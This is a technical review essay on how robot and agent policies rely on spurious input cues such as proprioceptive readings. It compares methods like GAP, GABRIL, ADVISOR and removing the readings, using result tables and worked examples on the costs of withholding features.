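Real transitions are gradual, so GAP doesn't use the division points directly. It trains an LSTM, a network that processes sequences, to estimate from the changes in the readings the probability ρ that a step belongs to a transition. The proprioceptive branch's weights ω then follow the update

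ω ← ω − λ(1 − ρ) · η∇L

where η is the learning rate, L is the imitation error and λ is 0.3. In a steady movement, with ρ = 0, the branch learns at 30% of the normal rate. At ρ = ½ it learns at 15%, and at ρ = 1 it doesn't learn at all. GAP applies this during the first 50 of 100 passes through the data, and the image branch learns at the normal rate throughout.

The table gives success rates in percent on eight simulated tasks, averaged over five training runs. Fixed-rate masking hides the readings with the same probability at every step.

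| Task | Images only | Both inputs | Both, fixed-rate masking | Both, GAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-place | 91.8 | 78.4 | 86.4 | 94.2 |
| Assembly | 82.6 | 74.6 | 89.2 | 94.2 |
| Disassemble | 84.4 | 79.6 | 83.8 | 91.4 |
| Push-wall | 63.2 | 54.4 | 79.2 | 73.6 |
| Bin-picking | 63.2 | 48.8 | 60.4 | 70.4 |
| Hammer into drawer | 85.8 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 91.0 |
| Stack | 65.8 | 54.6 | 61.8 | 77.6 |
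| Threading | 43.6 | 33.2 | 47.2 | 53.0 |
| Average | 72.6 | 62.8 | 73.3 | 80.7 |

Adding the readings without a safeguard lowered performance in all eight tasks. Fixed-rate masking brought the average back to about the level of images alone, and GAP raised it well above that level. MS-Bot, an earlier method that gives the policy information about the stage of the task, averaged 76.7. On six tasks with real robot arms, GAP succeeded in 99 of 120 trials, compared with 76 for images alone and 52 for both inputs without a safeguard.

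GAP also improved Octo, a large pretrained robot model, when Lu and colleagues fine-tuned it on four of the simulated tasks. Its average success rate rose from 73% with both inputs to 90% with GAP.

Push-wall is the only task where fixed-rate masking outperformed GAP. The robot has to push a cylinder to a target that is hidden from the camera behind a wall but is in the same place in every trial. When the robot's movement changes, the policy doesn't need to rely more on the images, because they don't show the target and the arm's own position is a reliable guide to it. GAP can't account for this because it estimates ρ from motion alone. But when Lu and colleagues replaced the last part of the network with a diffusion model, GAP did better on push-wall too, by 88% to 83%.

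They also moved the objects to positions outside the range in the demonstrations:

| Task | Images only | Both inputs | Both, GAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 78% | 62% | 88% |
| Bin-picking | 59% | 32% | 67% |
| Stack | 63% | 49% | 72% |
| Threading | 32% | 28% | 49% |
| Cube into drawer, real arm | 12 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Handover, two real arms | 12 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

Across the four simulated tasks, moving the objects lowered performance by an average of about 10 points for the policy with both inputs, about 6 for the image-only policy and about 5 for GAP. So with GAP, the readings no longer make the drop larger. GAP already had most of its lead over the image-only policy before the objects were moved.

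### Does the timing matter?

Lu and colleagues describe GAP as adjusting the gradient at each time step, but their pseudocode averages ρ over a whole training batch of 128 examples. If the examples come from random points in the demonstrations and ρ has a standard deviation of 0.3 between them, the batch average has a standard deviation of only 0.3/√128, or about 0.03. GAP would then scale the proprioceptive branch's gradient by almost the same factor in every batch, slowing that branch's learning for the first half of training whatever the robot was doing.

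The other experiments don't settle which description is right. Replacing GAP's division points with those from a clustering method that ignores the order of events lowered success on threading from 52% to 37%, and using points chosen by people lowered it to 47%. This suggests that timing matters, though a different set of points would also change the average ρ. Moving the division points at random had little effect, lowering threading from 52% to 49% and leaving the real-arm cube task at 85%. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the LSTM smoothing out errors, but a method that depended only on the average ρ would behave the same way. Their ablations don't include a run with one constant factor at every step, which would distinguish the two explanations.

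Lu and colleagues write that a small λ weakens the readings' gradient too little and a large one destabilises training, but in their equation a small λ weakens the gradient more. The test results fit the equation fairly well. At λ = 0.8, which is closest to ordinary training, the policy scored 70% on assembly and 37% on threading, near the 75% and 33% of the policy with both inputs and no adjustment. At λ = 0.1 it scored 77% and 41%, nearer the image-only policy's 83% and 44%. The good results came from values between 0.2 and 0.4, where the policy still learns from the readings, but slowly.

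A reimplementation of GAP has to apply the factor to the update itself rather than to the gradient. Lu and colleagues train with the Adam optimiser, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so a nearly constant factor on the gradient would mostly cancel out.

### Weakening is not withholding

There is better evidence that GAP improves the image branch. Lu and colleagues froze that branch after training and trained a new output network on its features alone. GAP raised success from 61% to 74% on assembly and from 26% to 41% on threading. When the objects were moved, it raised success on assembly from 45% to 69%.

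But GAP doesn't prevent the policy from using proprioception. The readings stay in the input in every state, during training and afterwards. The layers that combine the two branches learn at full speed, so they can give the readings a large weight, and the proprioceptive branch also learns at full speed in the second half of training. Randomising a feature throughout a region gives the network a reason to ignore it there, whereas GAP only gives the network more time to learn to use the other input.

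A policy like this could still follow its readings when they are misleading. In *ReViP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on π₀, a large robot model that receives images, instructions and proprioceptive readings. They closed the gripper too early beside a cup, so the readings suggested a successful grasp while the images showed the cup still standing. In 46 of 50 trials, the robot carried on to the goal without the cup. Replacing the readings with zeros reduced this to 17 trials, but success under normal conditions fell from 70% to 40%.

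ReViP gives the images more influence and leaves the readings unchanged. A separate vision-language model describes the stage of the task from the current images, for example that the object has fallen out of the gripper. A small network converts this description into a scale and a shift for the robot model's visual and language features. Li and colleagues report a 26% gain over π₀ on eight simulated tasks with dropped, swapped or relocated objects. Like GAP, ReViP changes the balance between the inputs from moment to moment but does not guarantee that the policy ignores either of them.

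### Using human gaze to choose, frame by frame

GAP acts on a whole input at a time. In a camera image, the relevant part can also move from one frame to the next, and one way to find it is to record where the expert is looking. *GABRIL* turns these recordings into a mask for each frame. It places a soft, round spot at the expert's gaze point, then adds fainter and wider spots for the gaze points in the frames just before and after:

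ḡᵢ = Σⱼ α^|j| · N(gaze point in frame i + j, variance γ²β^(−2|j|))

Here j runs from −k to k, N is a two-dimensional bell curve, and α and β are below 1. Places where the gaze rests gain weight over several frames, while places it only sweeps across mostly fade out. Including later frames makes sense because people often look at things shortly before those things become important. Rescaling the result to between 0 and 1 gives the mask gᵢ.

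The policy still receives the whole image. Training adds a penalty when the network is active in the wrong places:

L = L_BC + λ · average of (Aᵢ − gᵢ)²

L_BC is the ordinary cloning error. Aᵢ is a map of activity in the network's last convolutional layer. To compute it, GABRIL averages the magnitude of the activations over all channels, applies a softmax and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The finished policy doesn't need an eye tracker.

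A short proof supports the idea, assuming that the expert's gaze doesn't depend on the spurious cues and that the network's features can be recovered from the activity map. The policy's action then depends only on what determines the gaze, so changing a cue can't change the action. The paper acknowledges that neither assumption fully holds, since experts get distracted and a network needs features that a gaze map can't capture. In practice, the loss affects where the network is active, and weak activity at a cue's location could still influence the action.

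The main test used 15 Atari games and 1,160 minutes of human play. As in de Haan and colleagues' experiments, one version of each game showed the previous action on the screen. The table gives the average improvement in score over ordinary cloning on the same version of the game. OREO hides whole objects at random during training, and GMD drops parts of the network's activity based on gaze.

| Method | Normal screen | Previous action on screen |
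|---|---|---|
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| OREO | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| GMD | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| GABRIL with OREO | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| GABRIL with GMD | 22.7% | 32.7% |

On normal screens, using gaze did no better than hiding objects at random, which needs no eye tracker. It did better when there was a planted cue to avoid, as one would expect if the loss steers the network away from such cues. The paper's headline figure of 179% seems to be the ratio of the improvement from GABRIL combined with GMD to the improvement from the best earlier method. That ratio averages about 1.79 over the two versions, which makes the improvement 79% larger rather than 179% larger.

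The protection was far from complete. In 11 of the 15 games, GABRIL scored lower with the previous action on screen than ordinary cloning did without it, so someone who knew where the cue was would usually have done better to cover it. In DemonAttack, for instance, GABRIL raised the score from 263 to 437 when the cue was present, but ordinary cloning scored 734 when it was absent.

A second test used CARLA, a driving simulator, with 71 minutes of recorded driving over ten routes. GABRIL's driving score was 8.2% higher than that of ordinary behavior cloning on routes from the training data and 8.5% higher on new ones. GABRIL doesn't target confusion that arises over time, such as a policy's tendency to repeat the expert's last action, but the paper suggests using gaze against it in future work.

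*AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani et al., 2025) replaces the eye tracker with a vision-language model. The model summarises each demonstration, and an object detector tracks the objects in it. For each stretch of frames in which the same objects are visible, the model receives the first frame and the expert's action, and selects the objects that matter for that action. It should select a pedestrian in the road, for example, but not one on the pavement. Training then penalises activity away from the selected objects.

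On the same driving data, this raised the score from 47.83 to 62.36 on familiar routes and from 12.20 to 30.17 on new ones, beating every gaze-based method, including GABRIL. With a real robot arm and distracting objects in the background, it lifted a carrot in 7 of 10 trials and pulled a pot in 6 of 10, compared with 1 and 0 for ordinary cloning. The differences are large, though each task had only 10 trials.

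The method's weakness is how it decides where one stretch ends and the next begins. It starts a new stretch only when an object appears or disappears, so if a pedestrian steps off the pavement while the same objects stay in view, the mask can keep treating that pedestrian as irrelevant.

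## When the remaining features cannot support the whole task

Withholding a spurious cue costs little if the remaining features still determine the right action. A feature set F is sufficient for a set of states if some policy that receives only those features acts optimally in all of them:

there is a policy π such that Q*(s, π(s_F)) = max over a of Q*(s, a) for every state s in the set

Here s_F is the state with only the features in F. This is the earlier test of whether a feature is irrelevant to the best action, applied jointly to all the features withheld in training.

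Whether a feature set is sufficient depends on which states the policy must handle. In the taxi world, the taxi's position and the passenger's location are sufficient until the pick-up but not afterwards. Adding the passenger descriptor makes the set sufficient after the pick-up too, but only when the passenger fits the pattern. Withholding a cue is meant to keep the policy working after a correlation breaks, so the remaining features must also be sufficient in states where it has broken, even if the training data contain none.

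If F isn't sufficient, states that require different actions look the same to the policy. *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (2021) uses the word "aliases" for this. With the passenger aboard, there are 25 × 4 = 100 combinations of taxi position and destination, but a policy without the destination or the descriptor receives only 25 different inputs. The environment hasn't changed, but the agent now faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) because it receives an observation o = f(s) instead of the state s.

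The same paper names two of Walsh and colleagues' conditions for merging states. A representation is π*-sufficient if the states it merges have the same optimal policy, and Q*-sufficient if they have the same optimal value for every action. Both definitions depend on a set of reward functions, so features sufficient for one task may not be sufficient for another.

### Two policies that can do part of the job

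Gajcin and Dusparic trained two restricted policies that illustrate the problem. One taxi policy receives neither the destination nor the descriptor. It can learn to pick up the passenger but not to deliver them, because its input contains no information about where the passenger wants to go.

The other is the driving policy that doesn't receive the other car's action. It stops correctly at a red light, but Gajcin and Dusparic's two accounts of whether it can also avoid collisions seem to conflict. Both can be true if the answer depends on how the other car behaves. If that car moves whenever it legally can, the policy can predict its action from the light and the positions, so it doesn't need to receive it. If the car sometimes stalls at a green light, the policy can't tell whether it is moving or stalled when it has to choose. It then still obeys red lights but can't reliably avoid collisions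 unless it waits for an empty square each time.

ReCCoVER's tests last one step in the traffic world and three in the taxi world, which is too short to reveal this kind of weakness. In a three-step test that starts at a pick-up, a policy that can only pick up passengers may look as good as a complete one. Success in such a test is evidence that the features are sufficient near the starting state, which is enough for recommending features for a region, as ReCCoVER does.

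### What a hidden destination costs

An example with invented distances shows how much a missing feature can lower the score. Suppose the passenger is aboard, 190 steps are left, each step subtracts 1 point and delivery adds 20. The four destinations are equally likely. Reaching any landmark and attempting a drop-off there takes 10 steps, and a wrong attempt has no effect other than using those steps.

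A policy that receives the destination as input delivers in 10 steps and earns 10 points, which is 20 for the delivery minus 1 per step. A policy without that input can still visit the landmarks in turn if it has a memory of where it has been. It then delivers after 10, 20, 30 or 40 steps, for returns of 10, 0, −10 and −20, which average −5.

A fixed policy without memory does far worse. Its input is the same after a failed attempt as before, so it keeps trying the same landmark until time runs out. Its average return is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × (−190) = −140.

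Random choices help even a policy without memory. Suppose the landmarks lie on a ring road, so the taxi can keep circling using only its position. Each time the policy acts at a landmark, it tries to drop off the passenger with probability 5/6 and drives on with probability 1/6. It wastes an average of five attempts at each wrong landmark and sometimes drives past the right one, but its average return is about −21.

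| Policy | Average return |
|---|---|
| Sees the destination | 10 |
| Can't see it, remembers the landmarks already tried | −5 |
| Can't see it, no memory, random choices | about −21 |
| Can't see it, no memory, fixed choices | −140 |

Hiding the destination lowers the score by 15 points if the policy has memory and by 150 if it has neither memory nor randomness. A researcher who trained only policies with neither would greatly overestimate how much the task depends on the destination feature.

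### Policies without memory

A fully observed task with finitely many states always has an optimal policy that is fixed and needs no memory. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994), show that this guarantee fails when two states look alike. Their smallest example has two states, and the agent receives the same observation in both. In each state, one action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action gives −R and leaves the agent where it is. The rewarded action is different in the two states.

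| Policy | Return | Return if R = 1 and γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the state | R/(1 − γ) | 10 |
| Alternates between the actions, starting with the wrong one | −R + γR/(1 − γ) | 8 |
| Tosses a fair coin at every step | 0 | 0 |
| Always takes the same action, starting with the right one | R − γR/(1 − γ) | −8 |

All the gaps in the table grow without limit as R grows, so confusing two states can lower the return by any amount. A random policy can beat every fixed memoryless policy by any amount, and still fall short of a policy that sees the state by any amount. The size of these gaps depends on the reward scale, since multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies every gap by ten. But a return of −8 is close to the worst possible return of −10, so the loss is large at any scale. The alternating policy does well because it uses a small amount of memory to track whether the current step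 is odd or even.

Singh and colleagues also analyse Q-learning on such observations. The estimates converge if the agent explores with a fixed policy that tries every action everywhere. However, each estimate averages over the hidden states in proportion to how often the agent visits them under that policy, so the values depend on how the agent explores. Singh and colleagues conjecture that Q-learning won't in general find even the best fixed memoryless policy. This is another reason ReCCoVER's comparison policies, which learn with DQN, may fail even when their features are sufficient.

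Littman showed that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites this result but notes that memoryless policies often perform fairly well in practice, especially with learning methods that concentrate on total reward rather than one-step consistency. In *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, Williams and Singh study stochastic memoryless policies partly because methods that reconstruct the state from memory are "notoriously expensive".

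### How large can the loss be?

A feature set can be sufficient for acting but not for learning, as Jong and Stone's four-state example showed. Walsh and colleagues give another example, a grid with four variables: the coordinates X and Y, a colour and a counter. One action raises the colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour, and another raises the counter, with a constant penalty of 1. X alone is enough to identify the best action in every state. Preserving the value of the best action also requires Y. Preserving the value of every action requires the colour as well, because it determines the penalty for an action the agent should never take. A planner that keeps only X ends up with a suboptimal policy, even though the optimal policy depends only on X.

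States rarely agree exactly, so Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, study merging states that are only similar. They prove that if the optimal value of each action differs by at most ε between merged states, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)², which is the bound Raman and colleagues apply to concepts. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only if ε is below (1 − γ)/2. With γ = 0.99, total value can reach 100, and ε must be below 0.005.

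The two-state example shows why the condition is so strict. With the payoffs rescaled to 1 and 0 and γ = 0.9, the right action is worth 10 and the wrong one 9, because a single mistake loses only one step's reward. Merging the states therefore gives ε = 1, a tenth of the total value. But a policy that always takes the same action repeats the mistake forever and loses at least 9 of the 10 points. The bound on the loss is 200, more than the 10 points available, so it guarantees nothing here. Abel and colleagues also bound the loss from merging states with similar rewards and transitions, but that bound contains another factor of 1/(1 − γ) and grows with the number of states.

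There are tasks where leaving features out costs nothing. Chitnis and Lozano-Pérez consider variables that the agent can't affect and prove that it can ignore a group of them without loss under three conditions:

- The ignored variables don't affect the reward.
- They don't affect how the agent's actions change the rest of the state.
- They evolve independently of the variables that the agent keeps.

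A policy may also need features that don't affect reward directly but help predict the variables that do, and these are easy to overlook. Suppose a robot has to reach an object that another agent can carry away. That agent's state doesn't enter the reward, but it helps predict where the object will be. In a simulated crowd, a policy given only the variables that affect reward directly earned an average reward of 260, while one also given variables that help predict them earned 545. In a simulated factory, the figures were 186 and 226.

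The factory example also shows that whether features are sufficient for a task depends on how they are combined. A search that started with no variables and added them one at a time never completed the task, because several variables affected the reward and none helped by itself.

*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (Efroni, Foster and colleagues, 2022) studies a simpler case in which at most k of d features respond to the agent's actions, and those k also determine the reward. The other features change independently of the agent, like birds flying above a forest trail. If each feature takes S values, the paper's algorithm learns a nearly optimal policy from a number of trajectories that is polynomial in Sᵏ and log d, so adding irrelevant features makes learning only slightly harder. A traffic light violates the assumption because it affects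 the reward but doesn't respond to the driver's actions. Liu and colleagues' test also fails in this case.

Efroni and colleagues also explain why sufficiency is hard to check by experiment. An action may have a large effect on a feature only in a state that the agent must plan carefully to reach, so the feature looks irrelevant until the agent gets there.

### Imitating an expert who sees more

Imitation adds a difficulty, because the expert may have used information that the imitator lacks. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of a driver who can hear car horns. Three coin tosses, F, B and S, describe the cars in front, behind and to the side. The right action is 1 if an odd number of the tosses are 1 and 0 otherwise, and the driver can tell which from the horn. An imitator that can't hear but has cameras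 on all three positions can work out the same answer and score 1. Without the side camera, every policy scores 0.5, because S reverses the right answer half the time. A designer who masked the side camera to remove a spurious cue would cause the same loss.

Kumor and colleagues give an exact test for sequences of actions. It requires a causal diagram, which shows which variables influence which, including the hidden ones. The imitator chooses a set of inputs Zᵢ for each action Xᵢ, using only variables it has observed by then. The test works backwards from the last action, in a diagram where all later actions already use the imitator's inputs. Each action must satisfy one of two conditions:

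- Once the effects of Xᵢ are cut, Xᵢ is independent of the outcome given Zᵢ.
- Xᵢ no longer has any influence on the outcome.

If every action passes the test, copying the expert's probabilities P(Xᵢ | Zᵢ) reproduces the expert's performance exactly. If no choice of inputs passes, no policy the imitator could derive from the recordings matches the expert in every world that fits the diagram.

The second condition allows a later action to repair an earlier one. For example, a driver might hear on the radio which of two lanes is open ahead and move into it. Later, a sign shows the open lane, and the driver makes a final choice. The imitator has no radio, so its first choice is a guess. In the recordings, the driver's current lane and the sign always match the final choice, so either one predicts it perfectly. An imitator that bases its final choice on its current lane repeats its first guess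 and succeeds half the time, while one that uses the sign always succeeds. The current lane is therefore a spurious cue, and under the test it should be withheld. If the sign came after the final choice, no set of inputs would let the imitator succeed reliably.

Kumor and colleagues compared ways of choosing inputs on four small diagrams, with 10,000 random models of each. In one diagram, using every observed variable gave an average error of 0.13%, against 0.04% for the inputs that their test selected. In another, using only the expert's inputs that the imitator could observe gave 0.20%, against 0.05% for the selected inputs, because the imitator also needed a variable that the expert had not used. These errors are tiny, probably because a poor choice of inputs seldom does as much harm in a random model as in the driving example, but they show that including too many inputs or too few can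 cause bias.

The method is limited by its need for a causal diagram. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) also report in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* that the adjustment becomes impractical in long tasks with many variables, so they combine it with newer imitation algorithms. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) instead use the history of each run to correct for hidden variables, and they give an upper bound on how far the imitator can fall behind the expert.

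What does ordinary cloning learn when the expert's information is missing? Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove that the student's policy is an average of the teacher's over everything the student can't distinguish:

π_student(o) = E[π_teacher(s) | f(s) = o]

Suppose an agent stands at the middle of a line that runs from −10 to 10, with a goal at one end, and can see one square in each direction. The teacher knows where the goal is and walks straight to it. The student averages "always left" and "always right", so it moves left or right at random until it sees an end. This takes 9² = 81 steps on average, while walking straight in either direction would take 9. The student's best available policy is to choose a direction and turn back if necessary, but the teacher never turns back, so the demonstrations contain no examples of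 turning back.

The average can also be worse than doing nothing. In a task called Poisoned Doors, one door gives a reward of 1 but requires a code that the agent has to learn. Of the other doors, one gives 2 and the rest give −2. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and opens it. With four doors, a student that copies the teacher without this knowledge picks one of the three unlocked doors at random and averages −⅔, although it could get 1 by learning the code. Cloning fails in this way only if the withheld feature influenced the teacher. Masking the brake light therefore doesn't cause this failure, because the human driver never used it.

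Their method, ADVISOR, detects these states during training with a second network output that learns only by imitation. The main policy imitates the teacher where this second output can match it, and learns mostly from reward elsewhere. The weight on imitation is exp(−αd), where d measures the mismatch between the teacher and the second output. In Poisoned Doors, the best version of ADVISOR earned a reward of 1, while pure imitation earned −0.59 and pure reinforcement learning earned 0. In a simulated indoor navigation task with a known goal position, ADVISOR succeeded 88.2% of the time, against 76.7% for imitation and 79.0% for reinforcement learning. In a harder task, finding a named type of object, it learned faster but finished slightly behind reinforcement learning, at 29.9% against 31.6%. ADVISOR helps the student use the features it has, but it can't supply the missing information,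 and it needs a reward.

### Restoring what the task needs

One remedy is to switch between restricted policies, each with enough features for its own region. The taxi can use a policy without the destination until the pick-up and one without the descriptor afterwards, and region-specific training combines both in one network. Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues (2020) prove in *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions* that suitable combinations of merged states and options can still represent nearly optimal policies. However, switching allows a feature outside its forbidden region, where it may also mislead the policy. The feature can also affect behaviour inside that region if the agent uses it to detect the region. A driving agent that recognises a red light by its colour avoids this problem, but one that infers the red light from a stopped car ahead is again relying on the other driver.

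Memory helps if past observations contain the missing information or if the agent can discover it by acting. The taxi's tour works because a failed attempt rules out a landmark and incurs only a small penalty. If a wrong attempt ended the episode, remembering it would be useless. Memory also gives a policy access to the history that cloned policies use to repeat the expert's last action, and it can let a policy keep using a feature in a region where that feature is withheld. Gajcin and Dusparic's retrained taxi policy receives the descriptor until the pick-up. Their network has no memory, but one with memory could store the descriptor and use it in place of the destination after the pick-up. To prevent this, a designer would have to clear the memory at the pick-up or withhold the descriptor from the start.

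A new source can sometimes supply the information without the cue. The side camera does this for the driver who can't hear horns, and wider camera coverage can do it for a robot without proprioception. This doesn't work in the traffic world, where the useful information and the cue are the same fact, whether the car ahead is moving. An agent that sees that car's last two positions can use them to avoid hitting it or to copy it through a red light, and only the region distinguishes the good use from the bad one.

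The remaining option is to withhold the cue only part of the time, but the policy can still use it whenever it is visible. The harm from using it depends on whether the policy can recover from a wrong guess. Suppose the taxi never sees the destination but sees the descriptor. A memoryless policy drives to the landmark the descriptor suggests and stays there, while a policy with memory goes there first and then visits the others.

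| How often the descriptor is right | Return without memory | Return with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of passengers | −10 | 8 |
| 25%, no better than chance | −140 | −5 |
| Never | −190 | −10 |

If the policy has memory, using the descriptor raises the score 13 points above the tour's −5 while the correlation holds, and lowers it by at most 5 when the correlation breaks. But the policy has to learn during training to move on after a failed attempt. If the descriptor is always right in training, the policy never needs the rest of the tour and may not learn it. As with other cues, dropout with an indicator wouldn't fix this, but randomising the descriptor in some episodes, without marking which ones, would reward the policy for continuing to search.

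## How much robustness withholding gains and how much performance it costs

Two numbers describe a restricted policy: how well it performs where the cue still holds, and how well it performs where the cue breaks. Comparing them with the same two numbers for an unrestricted policy gives a cost and a gain:

cost = unrestricted performance − restricted performance, where the cue holds

gain = restricted performance − unrestricted performance, where the cue breaks

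In the CartPole experiment with the heavy pole, for example, deleting the eight spurious features had a cost of 144 (490 − 346) and a gain of 333 (347 − 14). If the cue breaks in a fraction p of episodes, the restriction pays off on average when

p > cost / (cost + gain)

Here that is 144/477, or about 30% of episodes. Someone who expects the cue to fail once in a hundred episodes would do better to keep it, unless a single failure would do serious harm.

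### A linear example

Suppose the right action c is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The policy receives a legitimate reading x = c + noise, where the noise has mean zero and variance 1, and a cue z that is +1 or −1. In the original data, z equals c 95% of the time, so their correlation is 0.9. During training, the designer replaces z with +1 or −1, chosen with equal probability, in a random fraction q of the examples, without marking which ones. This lowers the correlation to r = 0.9(1 − q).

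A linear policy predicts w_x·x + w_z·z. To minimise the average squared error, its weights must satisfy

2w_x + r·w_z = 1

r·w_x + w_z = r

because x² averages 2, z² and cx average 1, and xz and cz average r. The solution is

w_x = (1 − r²)/(2 − r²) and w_z = r/(2 − r²)

If the cue's correlation with the right action is ρ in use, the policy's squared error is

(1 − w_x)² + w_x² + w_z² − 2ρ·w_z(1 − w_x)

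| Share of examples randomised (q) | Weight on x | Weight on the cue | Error while the cue holds (ρ = 0.9) | Error when the cue is noise (ρ = 0) | Error when the cue reverses (ρ = −0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 1.30 | 2.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Predicting 0 every time would give an error of 1, so the unrestricted policy does worse than a constant guess once the cue becomes noise. Randomising half of the examples achieves 84% of the possible gain against a reversed cue, with 47% of the full loss in task performance.

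The best q depends on how often the cue will reverse. If it reverses in a fraction p of uses, its average correlation with the right action is 0.9(1 − 2p). Training with q = 2p produces that correlation, so it gives the lowest average error. If the cue reverses one time in ten, randomising 20% of the examples is best on average. Removing the cue completely is best on average only if it reverses at least half the time. Someone who cares about the worst case would still remove it, since 0.50 is the lowest error in the last column.

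Withholding a cue doesn't reduce performance when the other features are sufficient, and the example approaches that case as x becomes less noisy. If the noise has variance 0.01, removing the cue raises the error only from 0.0095 to 0.0099. The robustness gain also shrinks, because an ideal predictor gives the cue little weight when x is this accurate, and reversing the cue raises its error only to 0.018. But networks trained on limited data aren't ideal predictors, and they can rely heavily on a cue even when another input would be enough. Withholding the cue can then make them much more robust with almost no loss of performance.

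### Removing a robot's readings of its own body

Researchers disagree about whether to withhold proprioception entirely. GAP only slows a policy's learning from proprioceptive readings, while *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* removes them and reports the best results without them.

The team fine-tuned π₀ with and without the readings. For each of three pick-and-place tasks, they collected 300 demonstrations at a table height of 80 cm. They also restricted where the objects could be, so when the robot had to put a pen into a holder, for example, the holder never moved. They then tested the policies with the table at 72 and 90 cm, and with the target object shifted horizontally by 5 and 10 cm. Removing the readings raised average success from 0% to 85% at the new heights and from 6% to 64% at the new horizontal positions. The horizontal average also includes two harder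 tasks. Success rose from 18% to 83% for folding a shirt and from 12% to 78% for fetching a bottle from a refrigerator.

In familiar conditions, withholding the readings barely changed the success rate. Both versions succeeded every time in the three pick-and-place tasks. Without the readings, success fell from 100% to 97% on the shirt task and rose from 90% to 93% on the bottle task. On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm follows written instructions, success rose from 93.8% to 94.5%.

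The pen task shows most clearly that the readings caused the failures:

| Treatment of the readings | 80 cm, as in training | 72 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| True readings | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Height reading corrected by hand for the table's height | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Random noise of up to 5 cm on the height reading in training | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
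| No readings | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| No readings, two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

Correcting the height reading by hand changed only one feature. The table was still at the new height and the cameras showed it there, but the robot succeeded as soon as the reading matched the training data. This is more direct evidence that the reading caused the failures than removing the readings provides, because removal changes the whole policy.

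Adding noise to the readings helped at the new table heights and caused no loss at the original height. The noise covered shifts of up to 5 cm, but the table moved by 8 and 10 cm, so the policy still received readings outside its training range, and a wider range might have worked better. With the wide-angle cameras, adding noise gave an average of 63% at the new heights, compared with 98% for withholding the readings. Collecting demonstrations at ten table heights between 75 and 84 cm gave only 12%, although the test heights were outside that range too.

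These experiments were designed to make the readings misleading. The table stayed at one height, so the hand's height during a grasp was nearly the same in every demonstration, and a policy could learn to go to that height without using vision. The measured gain is therefore close to the most that removing the readings could achieve. Other kinds of policy also benefited, with success at new heights rising from 0% to 93% for ACT and from 0% to 87% for a diffusion policy.

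Removing the readings also helped when the team moved shirt-folding to a second robot, using 100 new demonstrations. After 5,000 training steps, the policy succeeded 70% of the time without the readings and 33% with them. The two robots measure the hand's position from different origins, so a policy that uses the readings has to relearn what they mean.

The paper also states two limitations. A policy that relies only on images may need more training when the background changes. If a task needs only one arm of a two-armed robot, an unfamiliar view from the idle arm's camera can make that arm move unexpectedly.

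### The case for keeping the readings

Li and colleagues, who developed ReViP, made a similar diagnosis but concluded that the readings carry information that vision alone can't recover. In their failed-grasp test, zeroing π₀'s readings cut the number of trials in which the robot carried on without the cup from 46 to 17 out of 50, but success under normal conditions fell from 70% to 40%. On LIBERO, success fell from 94.2% to 90.5%, with the largest losses on tasks that vary the goal and tasks with many steps.

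ReViP, which keeps the proprioceptive readings, did better than π₀ both in familiar conditions and when something went wrong. Its LIBERO average was 95.9%. On five simulated tasks in which the robot drops the object, average success rose from 38% to 62%. On five real-robot tests, two of which included a dropped object, it rose from 62% to 88%. Part of this improvement probably comes from the second vision-language model, which gives the policy a description of the scene that plain π₀ doesn't receive. The result shows that a policy can keep proprioception and recover from a dropped object, but it doesn't measure what the readings contribute.

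Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, measured that contribution more directly. They fine-tuned a separate copy of π₀.₅, the successor to π₀, for each way of supplying the readings, and one copy without them. The readings could enter as text in the instruction, as extra inputs to the vision-language part of the model, or through several routes into the part that generates actions. They tested each copy on 45 short simulated kitchen tasks, with 50 trials per task. The table gives success rates in percent for four of the six versions.

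| Tasks | No readings | Readings as text | Readings beside the images | Separate network for readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing | 61.7 | 68.7 | 63.2 | 61.6 |
| Doors, drawers and other jointed objects | 62.7 | 64.3 | 68.8 | 68.5 |
| Knobs and switches | 39.5 | 40.3 | 38.3 | 42.8 |
| Average | 54.6 | 57.7 | 56.8 | 57.6 |

All five ways of supplying the readings scored higher on average than the version without them, but only the text version's advantage of 3.1 points had a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero, and only just (0.2 to 6.1). The interval accounts for the choice of tasks but not for variation between training runs, and most of the results come from one run. No method was best on all three kinds of task.

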